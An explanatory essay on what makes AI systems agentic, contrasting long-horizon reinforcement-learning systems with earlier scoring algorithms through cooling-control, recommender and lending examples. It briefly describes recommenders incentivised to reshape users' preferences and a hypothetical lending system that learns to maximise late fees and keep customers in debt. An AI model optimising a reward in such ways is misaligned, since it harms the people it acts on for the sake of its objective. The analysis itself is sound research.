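# Why research on AI agency focuses on reinforcement-learning systems that act alone over long periods

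## What kind of system is meant, and who singled it out?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher total score over time. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play board games and video games, run the cooling systems of large buildings, and choose what social media users see next. Designers define the goal as a score but don't specify how to achieve it, so the trained program can behave in ways they did not foresee.

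In June 2023, Chan, Salganik and 20 colleagues published *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held that year in Chicago. They argued that researchers who study discrimination and other harms from algorithms should anticipate the harms of systems whose agency is growing, rather than wait to document them afterwards. By agency they meant, roughly, the degree to which a system pursues a goal over time, acting directly and without being told how. They named four characteristics that tend to increase agency, and they set aside consciousness and moral responsibility. They mentioned RL systems that act alone over long periods as an example of increasingly agentic systems, introduced by "such as", rather than as the definition.

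Two earlier works had singled out RL itself. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) explained the method to people working on AI ethics and governance, and described the problems it could pose for human oversight, safety and data collection. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) traced the distinctive risks of RL to how designers specify the task, and proposed recording those choices in a regularly updated document.

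### How reinforcement learning works

A program that controls a building's cooling is a convenient example because a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane built one and published the details in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). The team tested it on a university campus and in a building that contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

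In RL terms, the program is the agent, and the environment is everything outside it, including the chillers and pumps, the weather, and the people in the rooms. "Agent" is a technical label here and, as Whittlestone and colleagues note, does not mean that the program is aware of its actions or responsible for them. Every five minutes the program receives the state, which consists of 50 sensor readings such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are running. It then issues an action, a list of twelve settings that includes target temperatures and on/off switches for equipment. Five minutes later it receives a new state and a reward, which here is the negative of the energy the plant used in the interval.

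The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and the purpose of training is to find a good one. In many RL systems the policy is a single neural network, but Luo and colleagues used two stages. First, a set of neural networks estimates how much energy the plant will use over a coming period if a given action is taken in a given state, and whether conditions will break any of 24 limits on comfort and safe operation. The program then considers about 100,000 permissible actions at each step, discards those predicted to break a limit, and usually issues the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it explores instead, favouring actions on which the networks' estimates disagree, because the outcome will improve those estimates. The networks are retrained every day on all the data collected so far, which changes the policy.

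Exploration matters. The building's older records came from a hand-written rule system that had issued many of the same settings throughout, so networks trained on them often predicted energy use from the state alone, without using the action. Their predictions of the past were accurate but didn't help in choosing what to do.

The same comparison distinguishes RL from similar systems. An ordinary thermostat also runs in a loop with its environment, reading the temperature and switching a furnace on or off. Gilbert and colleagues explain that engineers do not usually call this RL because experts set the parameters of the thermostat's policy, whereas in RL an algorithm finds them. Supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, also finds its own parameters, but it produces a prediction, such as tomorrow's energy use, and someone else decides how to act on it.

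Each trial lasted three months, with control alternating daily between the RL program and Trane's rules. The program used about 13% less energy than the rules at the mixed-use building and 9% less at the university. Some of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but let the chillers work more efficiently. The results are good but come from only two sites, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as field experiments rather than a broad rollout. The survey does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as RL without a public primary source establishing that it is.

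### The four conditions

Chan and colleagues gave the example of RL systems "capable of making decisions in an open-ended environment over long time horizons" and "without human intervention". A system can meet some of these four conditions without meeting the others.

The first condition is training by RL, which the cooling program meets and Trane's hand-written rules do not. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, is a less clear case. It chains together calls to the language model GPT-4 to carry out a task on the user's computer with little supervision. But GPT-4 had learned mainly by predicting text, not by trial and error on whole tasks of that kind. Chan and colleagues also observed that RL is not the only way to build an agent, which is one more reason to read their sentence as an example.

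An open-ended environment is one whose situations and useful actions nobody can list in advance. Go has more positions than any computer could store, but its rules fix every legal move, so it is not open-ended, and AlphaGo, the RL program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, fails the condition. DreamerV3, an RL system that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, comes much closer to meeting it. A Minecraft player has only a few keys to press, but no designer could write out the sequences of digging, crafting and exploring that might lead to a diamond. The cooling program, with its 50 readings and twelve settings, also fails the condition.

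Recommender systems can have short or long horizons. One that shows whichever video it predicts a person will watch longest optimises only for the next video. An RL recommender that maximises a user's engagement over a long period has to account for how today's video affects later visits. Several researchers whom Chan and colleagues cite argue that such a system has an incentive to change users' preferences, because users whose preferences have changed may be easier to keep engaged.

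How much humans intervene depends on how people deploy a system, so the same program can run with or without human approval. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, no person approved each setting, although the building's own software checked every action and could alter it. Whittlestone and colleagues had argued that approval may be impractical in a similar case, because a system that adjusts a building's energy use may make so many small decisions that nobody could review them even afterwards. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL program for hotel cooling that runs on 104 units in "shadow" mode, where it works through the same five-minute loop but only logs its advice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch that off.

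The kind of system Chan and colleagues had in mind must do more than operate without a human. Many factory robots run for long stretches without an operator, but the researchers deny that these robots have agency, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

Of the systems above, DreamerV3 most plausibly meets all four conditions, though only inside a game. None of the systems already in real-world use fully met all four. The cooling program had a closed environment, AutoGPT lacked the required training, and recommenders choose from a catalogue, although the people who respond to their choices are about as open-ended as an environment can be.

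### Planning horizon, time horizon and running time

The word "horizon" has acquired a second meaning since 2023, and people often confuse both meanings with the length of time a system runs.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action count in what the system is trained to maximise. This is what Chan and colleagues meant by "long time horizons". Designers choose it, and they have two common ways of doing so. One is a cut-off. Luo and colleagues counted energy use up to a fixed point ahead and ignored everything after it, partly because facility managers find a fixed window easier to understand. The other is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward, so that the system maximises

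r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Ali and colleagues set γ at 0.98 with steps of five minutes. A reward just under three hours away then counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a full day away counts about 0.3%.

The choice of planning horizon changes how a system behaves. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which may learn to brake hard just before every stop sign if its horizon is too short, or crawl along to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead if it is too long. Some decisions need more foresight than designers can provide. Luo and colleagues left the order in which a plant's chillers take turns out of their program because it can change only every few weeks, a timescale very different from those of the other decisions.

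METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, in which a task's length is the time it takes skilled people. The researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success against the human time to find where it crosses 50%. The time horizon was around 50 minutes for the leading models of March 2025. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also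 getting harder to measure.

In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) stressed that those hours measure the human labour replaced, not the time a machine spent working. According to METR's results page, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

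Running time is how long a system works before it stops or a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that in early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, was 4 hours 49 minutes of human work (with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty). METR's figure measures how hard a task the model can manage, while running time measures how long people let it run. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that its model could work alone for much longer, more than 30 hours.

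How long a system runs is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead it plans. The cooling program ran on alternate days for months without accounting for any effects weeks ahead.

### The two claims

Chan and colleagues presented their work as a continuation of research on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies about people without human intervention. For example, a program might score a loan application.

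One claim is that the systems are different, which the paper presents as a contrast between two bodies of work. It focuses on systems with increasing agency and emphasizes the "lack of explicit or low-level instructions for behaviour", meaning that people may specify a task without specifying how to solve it. The contrast is only worth drawing if earlier ADM systems had these features to a lesser degree.

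The paper's other claim is that such systems "have not been the focus of work in ADM", and that this is "simply because they have not yet seen widespread public deployment". The paper could be right about the facts in 2023 but wrong about the cause, if researchers had passed over these systems for some other reason, such as the methods they used or the laws they were writing for.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify were already using RL recommenders in their products, and they insist that such systems "are not speculative". Facebook alone had almost three billion users. At least one kind of long-horizon RL system was therefore in very wide public use when the paper appeared, unless these recommenders fall outside the description. The most plausible reason to exclude them is that they choose from a fixed catalogue.

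## What makes one system more agentic than another?

Whether RL recommenders belong among the systems that Chan and colleagues described depends partly on what "agency" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s and still have no standard definition. AI companies also disagree. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the language model direct its own process and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script unsupervised could satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

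### The four characteristics

Chan and colleagues avoided a yes-or-no definition. They listed four characteristics and proposed that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions for reaching it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action or can stop it before it takes effect.
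- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its designers have built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

A person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself. WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, already did this to some extent. The person saves work but loses control, because the system now decides which papers are relevant.

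Chan and colleagues said they treated agency as a matter of degree because existing definitions vary. They also wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and developers can lose control gradually. But they gave no weights for the four characteristics, so one system is clearly more agentic than another only if it is ahead on at least one and behind on none.

The fourth characteristic is also worded too broadly. It would include a model that predicts whether a borrower will default over the next five years, because the prediction has a long horizon, even though the model does no planning.

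The researchers distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define, following the roboticist George Bekey, as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period. Autonomy in this sense is closest to directness of impact. Their example of autonomy without agency, the factory robot, is slightly awkward. If agency comes in degrees, a robot that acts directly and works towards a measurable result should have a little of it, and confinement to a factory is not one of the four characteristics. A better explanation for the robot's low agency is that engineers script its movements, which leaves almost no underspecification and no planning.

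### Rival accounts

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent much more broadly, as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors or a screen. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* builds on the idea of a rational agent, which chooses the action it can expect to score best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designer built in. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. A scripted robot that runs alone for months is therefore autonomous by Bekey's definition but not by theirs.

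The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from what an observer needs to predict a system. Dennett (1971), *Intentional Systems*, uses the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from its circuits (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for either to be practical. The opponent does better to assume that the computer will make the best move given its goals and information (the intentional stance). In Dennett (1981), *True Believers*, the observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act accordingly.

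Almost anything can be treated as having beliefs and desires. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already predict this without the supposition. The thermostat is a borderline case, since describing what it "believes" may help a householder but adds nothing for an engineer who understands the mechanism. This seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett replies that people are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. In his example, Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics would still miss a real pattern, because many other movements would have placed the same order.

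Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a test that one can run as an experiment: an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

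0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, however well it does the job.

Under this test, a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will carry on as before, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different one. In the same way, Kenton and colleagues count the RL training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts. The cooling program that Luo and colleagues built falls in between, because the team retrained it every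 day. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a system's true objective, the method may label a step towards that objective as the goal.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, none of which requires human-like mental states. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy depends on how much the system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. Goal complexity increases with how much the system has to break a goal into subgoals and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

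Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, got 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same dimensions. The car is ahead on two dimensions and the language model on one, so the scores don't establish which is more agentic. The efficacy scale also gives some odd results. A thermostat scores 3, the same as Claude and higher than the Go program AlphaGo, which scores 1, because even a constrained effect on the physical world earns a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as a heuristic that needs refinement.

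Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy alone, which they define as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They separate this from agency with the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run in the background all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy, but it has little agency because it can do so little. Their five levels correspond to the user's role, and they illustrate each with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

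1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent needs something such as a password or permission for a consequential action.
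5. As an observer, the user can only watch the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, so the same model can operate at any level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. The levels are harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement until it reaches a target success rate. But an agent may need less help because it is more capable, and they wanted to keep autonomy separate from capability.

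### Six systems compared

The table applies these accounts to a thermostat, a factory robot that repeats a programmed sequence, a credit scorer that automatically rejects low-scoring applicants, a chess program that searches many moves ahead using hand-written rules, a feed recommender trained by RL to maximise long-term engagement, and a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task). The numbers are scores for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order.

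| System | Chan and colleagues | Russell and Norvig | Dennett | Kenton and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low: fixed rule | Agent without autonomy | Borderline | Only with its designers | 1, 3, 1, 1 | Not covered: no AI model |
| Factory robot | None | Agent without autonomy | No: the script is enough | Only with its programmers | 1, 3, 2, 1 | Not covered: no AI model |
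| Credit scorer | Low: each decision stands alone | Agent with little autonomy | No: the formula is enough | Training process only | 1, 2, 1, 1 | Level 5 if nobody can intervene |
| Chess program | Medium: plans, but only within a game | Agent with little autonomy | Yes | Only if it can take in new rules | 3, 1, 2, 1 | Level 5 during a game |
| RL feed recommender | High, within its catalogue | Agent with autonomy | Yes | Training process only | 3, 3, 2, 1 | Level 5 if nobody can steer it |
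| Coding agent | High | Agent with autonomy | Yes | Yes, if it can see that a command's effect has changed | 3, 3, 4, 3 | Any level, depending on settings |

Only some of these verdicts are the authors' own. Chan and colleagues judged the factory robot, Dennett the thermostat and the chess computer, and Kenton and colleagues the thermostat and RL policies. The chess program and the coding agent have the scores Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and today's coding agents would probably score higher. The remaining entries apply the published definitions, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of these entries.

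The accounts differ most on the chess program. Dennett was trying to explain what it is to have a belief, so he cared whether the intentional stance predicts the program's moves, not whether the moves matter to anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted to help regulators, for whom a program that can affect only a game is a minor concern.

The test that Kenton and colleagues propose doesn't separate the credit scorer from the recommender, because both training processes adapt, though to different outcomes. Retraining makes the scorer's predictions more accurate, whereas a recommender may adapt to the way its own recommendations change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues treat that second kind of adaptation as evidence that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. They wanted to find the decision-makers in a system before analysing its safety, and for that purpose the difference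 in outcomes matters more than the label "agent".

Kenton and colleagues treat learning as central to agency, as do Russell and Norvig, but the other accounts do not depend on how a system acquired its behaviour. On most of them, a system trained without RL can be just as agentic as one trained with it.

### Does talk of agency hide the people responsible?

Chan and colleagues discuss the objection that calling an algorithm an agent distracts attention from the people who built it. Daniel Leufer has described AI agency as a myth that masks human agency, and critics of such language also point to the often exploited workers whose labour AI systems depend on. A company may find it easier to avoid blame if it can say that "the agent" denied someone a loan.

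Chan and colleagues answer with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent with different information and incentives, without specifying how to do it. Delegating the task does not remove the principal's responsibility. For example, courts can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. People can likewise hold developers and companies responsible for what their systems do, and Chan and colleagues add that commercial pressure and company culture deserve scrutiny too. They also argue that anyone who rules out AI agency in advance will fail to notice when people are giving up their own agency.

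This reply shows that agency and human responsibility are compatible, but it is less helpful in deciding who should pay. Unlike an employee, a program can't share the blame, and a single system may have a developer, a company that deploys it and a user, all of whom could count as principals. Negligent hiring also generally requires that the employer knew or should have known of the danger, while Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" because designers cannot always foresee what a system will do.

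There is little evidence on whether the word shifts blame. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba in which people tended to hold developers, not the AI, morally responsible. This is mildly reassuring, but the robots in the survey were fictional.

A related objection is that words such as "agent", "goal" and "plan" are anthropomorphic and lead people to imagine a mind. Dennett considered a similar worry about explaining the behaviour of creatures on a distant planet. He called the practice "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it attributes rationality, perception and action to the creatures but no human feelings or outlook. The narrow definition is similarly innocent, because an investigator can check all four characteristics by looking at a system's instructions, training and behaviour, and at whether anyone approves its actions, without taking a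 view on its inner life.

The definition therefore involves no false claim about minds, but people may still take the word to mean something else. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that terms such as "pursue" and "choose" may mislead, and explain that they use them as shorthand for computational processes. The principal-agent comparison adds to the problem because it describes algorithms as having "incentives". The test from Kenton and colleagues helps because one can ask whether a system would act differently if its actions no longer produced a given result, without saying that the system wants anything. On balance, the narrow definition answers the charge that AI agency is a myth but only partly answers the charge that the term is misleading. Writers can reduce the risk by naming the characteristic they mean, such as the absence of human approval.

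### From characteristics to entry criteria

Because agency is a matter of degree, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had to choose a threshold for including systems in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of agentic systems. For the first edition, which describes the situation at the end of 2024, they adopted the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues and required a system to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. They also excluded systems that could not handle a diverse range of tasks. They included 67 systems but left out AutoGPT, which Chan and colleagues had used to illustrate growing agency, because they classed it as a development framework without a qualifying main product.

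Casper and colleagues also redefined long-term planning. Chan and colleagues had used the term for what designers built or trained a system to do over time. The Index uses it for the ability to reason about a problem, construct a plan and carry it out step by step. A language model can meet that condition even if its training never rewarded it for long-term consequences.

The second edition of the AI Agent Index, which covers systems available at the end of 2025, replaced the yardstick with four requirements that Staufer and colleagues drew from Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues. A system must meet all of them:

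- Autonomy means at least level 2 on the scale from Feng and colleagues, where user and agent share the planning and the work.
- Goal complexity means that the system can take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls, such as running a command or opening a web page.
- Environmental interaction means that it has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them, and can choose its tools.
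- Generality means that it can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

These criteria are easier to apply than the originals, but they are rough. Three tool calls might take a few seconds, which is a low bar for long-term planning. Staufer and colleagues also equate level 2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate autonomy," in which a system performs most tasks independently. That sounds closer to level 3.

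Besides being agentic, a system had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general-purpose tasks to enter the Index. It also had to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers admitted 30 of 95 candidates using these criteria, so a system's absence from the Index does not imply that it has little agency.

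The requirements do not include RL. A feed recommender fails the generality requirement however far ahead it optimises, while a language model that can use a computer could meet them all without any RL.

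## How do these systems differ from the automated decision-making studied before?

Much of the research on automated decision-making (ADM) concerns programs that score or sort people one case at a time. A bank scores a loan application, a court scores a defendant, or a hospital ranks its patients. Strictly, the term means that no person intervenes in the decision, but in many well-known cases a program produces the score and a person decides how to act on it.

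### What ADM research studied

In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described how existing law failed to deal with algorithmic bias. According to Kusner and Loftus's *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), machine-learning researchers launched the subfield of algorithmic fairness partly in response. Companies usually kept their programs secret, so researchers often had to test them from outside. They found, for example, that women were less likely than men to see online advertisements for highly paid jobs.

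Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had much better access. They studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the program gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit from the extra help.

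Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The program predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Black patients have less access to treatment, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by repeatedly swapping a healthier White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

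Criminal risk scores, which inform decisions about whether to detain or release people after an arrest, led to a dispute about what makes a score fair. Two reasonable tests can conflict. One is whether a score means the same thing in every group, and the other is whether the program makes mistakes equally often in every group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) credits Alexandra Chouldechova, who studied tools that predict reoffending, and Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors with pointing out this conflict.

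Suppose, for example, that 60% of people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk reoffend, whichever group they belong to. In a group of 1,000 people, 500 of them labelled high-risk, 600 do not reoffend, and 200 of those 600 (33%) were labelled high-risk. In another group of 1,000, with 200 labelled high-risk, 720 do not reoffend, and only 80 of those 720 (11%) were labelled high-risk. Although each label carries the same risk of reoffending in both groups, people who do not reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group.

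These methods rely on features that scoring programs usually have. The programs involve an identifiable decision, such as whether to enrol a patient or release a defendant. Researchers can compare the outputs across groups and use later events to measure how often they were wrong. A person could also review any individual case, as the hospital's doctors did for patients below the automatic cut-off. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that most AI applications supported identifiable decisions by people such as doctors, stockbrokers and lawyers, which made it fairly simple to keep a human in the loop.

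### One lender, two systems

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict whether each applicant will repay, and lends to everyone above a cut-off. If a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, a loan is profitable on average when

p − 4(1 − p) > 0

where p is the probability of repayment. The cut-off is therefore 80%. The model has no other role. Staff set the interest rate, write the letters and pursue missed payments.

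Now suppose the lender instead uses an RL system set to raise profit over five years. The system may change the lender's offers, messages and debt collection methods. Through trial and error, it might learn that offering a payment plan after one missed payment prevents many defaults, which would help both the lender and its customers. It might also learn that reminders sent just after the due date bring in more late fees, or that customers stay in debt longest if they receive a new offer whenever they have almost finished paying.

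| | Model that scores applicants | System that raises five-year profit |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender specifies | What to predict, and the cut-off | How to calculate profit, over what period, and which actions to allow |
| What the program produces | One score for each application | A sequence of offers, messages and collection steps for each customer |
| What counts as an error | A prediction that turns out wrong | No single action has a known right answer |
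| How to check for discrimination | Compare approval rates and error rates between groups | Compare what each group pays and owes over several years |
| What a person can review | Any application | Samples of customer histories, overall results and the list of permitted actions |

The contrast in instructions that Chan and colleagues emphasise is smaller than it first appears, because nobody tells a trained scoring model how to weigh income against past debts either. But the model's developers decide that it will produce a score, and the lender decides how to use that score. With the five-year system, the lender also lets training determine part of how the system pursues its goal.

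Chan and colleagues also had in mind systems that act over time in open-ended settings. The lender's system acts over time, but how open-ended its setting is depends on what the lender permits. The setting is open-ended if the system can write its own messages and design new loans, but if it only chooses among ten standard letters and a fixed range of interest rates, it resembles a recommender with a small catalogue.

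Whittlestone and colleagues focus on a different change, from systems that replace identifiable decisions to systems that control whole processes, such as the management of a city's resources. In the lender's case, reviewing a single reminder would reveal almost nothing, because each one might be polite, accurate and legal while the timing of thousands costs customers a great deal. Whittlestone and colleagues add that a system may continue to learn after deployment, possibly faster than people can follow. An audit from last month might then describe a policy that the system no longer uses.

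Small decisions can add up to a large harm even without RL. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the US. RL makes this problem harder because training can coordinate the small decisions to increase total reward.

### Outputs and specification

Gilbert and colleagues also argue that the main risks in RL come from how the task is first specified, including the actions, the rewards, and the information available to the system. In ordinary machine learning, they say, the main risks concern a model's outputs, such as whether its decisions are fair. They conclude that designers of RL systems need to examine the task specification before deployment as well as check behaviour afterwards.

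The lender must make many such choices. If late fees count as profit, training will favour actions that produce them. If the calculation stops after five years, a bankruptcy in year six does not count. If the system has no information about illness or job loss, it cannot learn to treat customers in temporary difficulty differently from those who could pay but don't. A comparison of approval rates might not reveal any of these problems.

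But the hospital program also had a specification problem. Its developers chose to predict cost, which by some measures of accuracy looked like a good substitute for health needs. That choice caused the harm, so even a more accurate prediction of cost could have left the bias in place. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that such convenient substitutes can be an important source of bias in many settings. Gilbert and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast if they mean that specification matters only in RL.

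More can still go wrong with the lender's system than with the hospital program. A bad target made the hospital program rank patients wrongly, but the hospital had already decided what help to offer. A bad reward in the lender's system could affect both who receives an offer and what the lender does to them afterwards. Its effects would also be harder to trace. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare each patient's score with their illnesses, whereas an investigator of the lender would have to work out which of many earlier actions contributed to a customer's debt.

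### Scorers also change the people they score

Researchers had already shown that earlier automated decision-making systems change the world they act in, so this trait alone does not distinguish reinforcement-learning systems from them.

Liu and colleagues studied how one round of lending affects the credit scores of two groups. They compared a lender that only maximises profit with lenders that must also follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same proportion of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to approve the same proportion of those in each group who would repay.

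The researchers used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, from which they estimated repayment rates for Black and non-Hispanic White borrowers. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower's expected change is then

75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender with an 80% cut-off stops well before that point. Demographic parity can push it further. If the disadvantaged group is small, the lender earns most of its profit from the larger group, so it keeps lending to that group at a high rate and raises the smaller group's rate to match. Some of the additional borrowers are unlikely to repay, and their losses can outweigh the other borrowers' gains.

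In the simulation, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the lender four times the profit from a repaid loan. It did not when a default cost ten times the profit, because the lender was more cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower the group's average in either case, although Liu and colleagues proved that it can under other conditions.

The result shows that a fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to protect, but not how often this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues assumed the changes in score rather than observing them, and assumed that rejection does not affect an applicant's score. They also found that fairness rules cause harm in fewer circumstances if lenders underestimate the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because some of the additional loans then correct the lender's mistake.

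*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on a population that the model has changed. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

The simplest example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper is a biased coin, and the same mathematics can also describe lending. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the lender predicted a risk of 50%, and that every additional ten points of predicted risk add two points of actual risk. A model trained on the original data predicts 70%. When the lender acts on that prediction, 74% default. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the figures settle at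 75%, where the prediction matches the default rate it helps to produce. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

Predicting a default risk of about 83% minimises the average squared error after borrowers have responded to the prediction, and about 77% of them then default. This prediction overstates the risk, but its average error is lower than the stable model's because pushing more borrowers into default makes the group easier to predict.

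Ordinary retraining doesn't search for that model. If D(θ) is the population that results from using a model with settings θ, the two procedures are:

- Retraining chooses the next θ to minimise error on D(θₜ), the population produced by the current model.
- Full optimisation chooses θ to minimise error on D(θ), the population that θ itself will produce.

Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, although the previous model helped to create them. Full optimisation accounts for the model's influence on the data, so it can favour a model that makes people more predictable.

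Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures the strength of that response, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function and β limits how quickly its slope can change. They also used credit data on 18,357 people to simulate a lender. The people could adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people adjusted these features slightly, but failed to settle when they adjusted them a lot.

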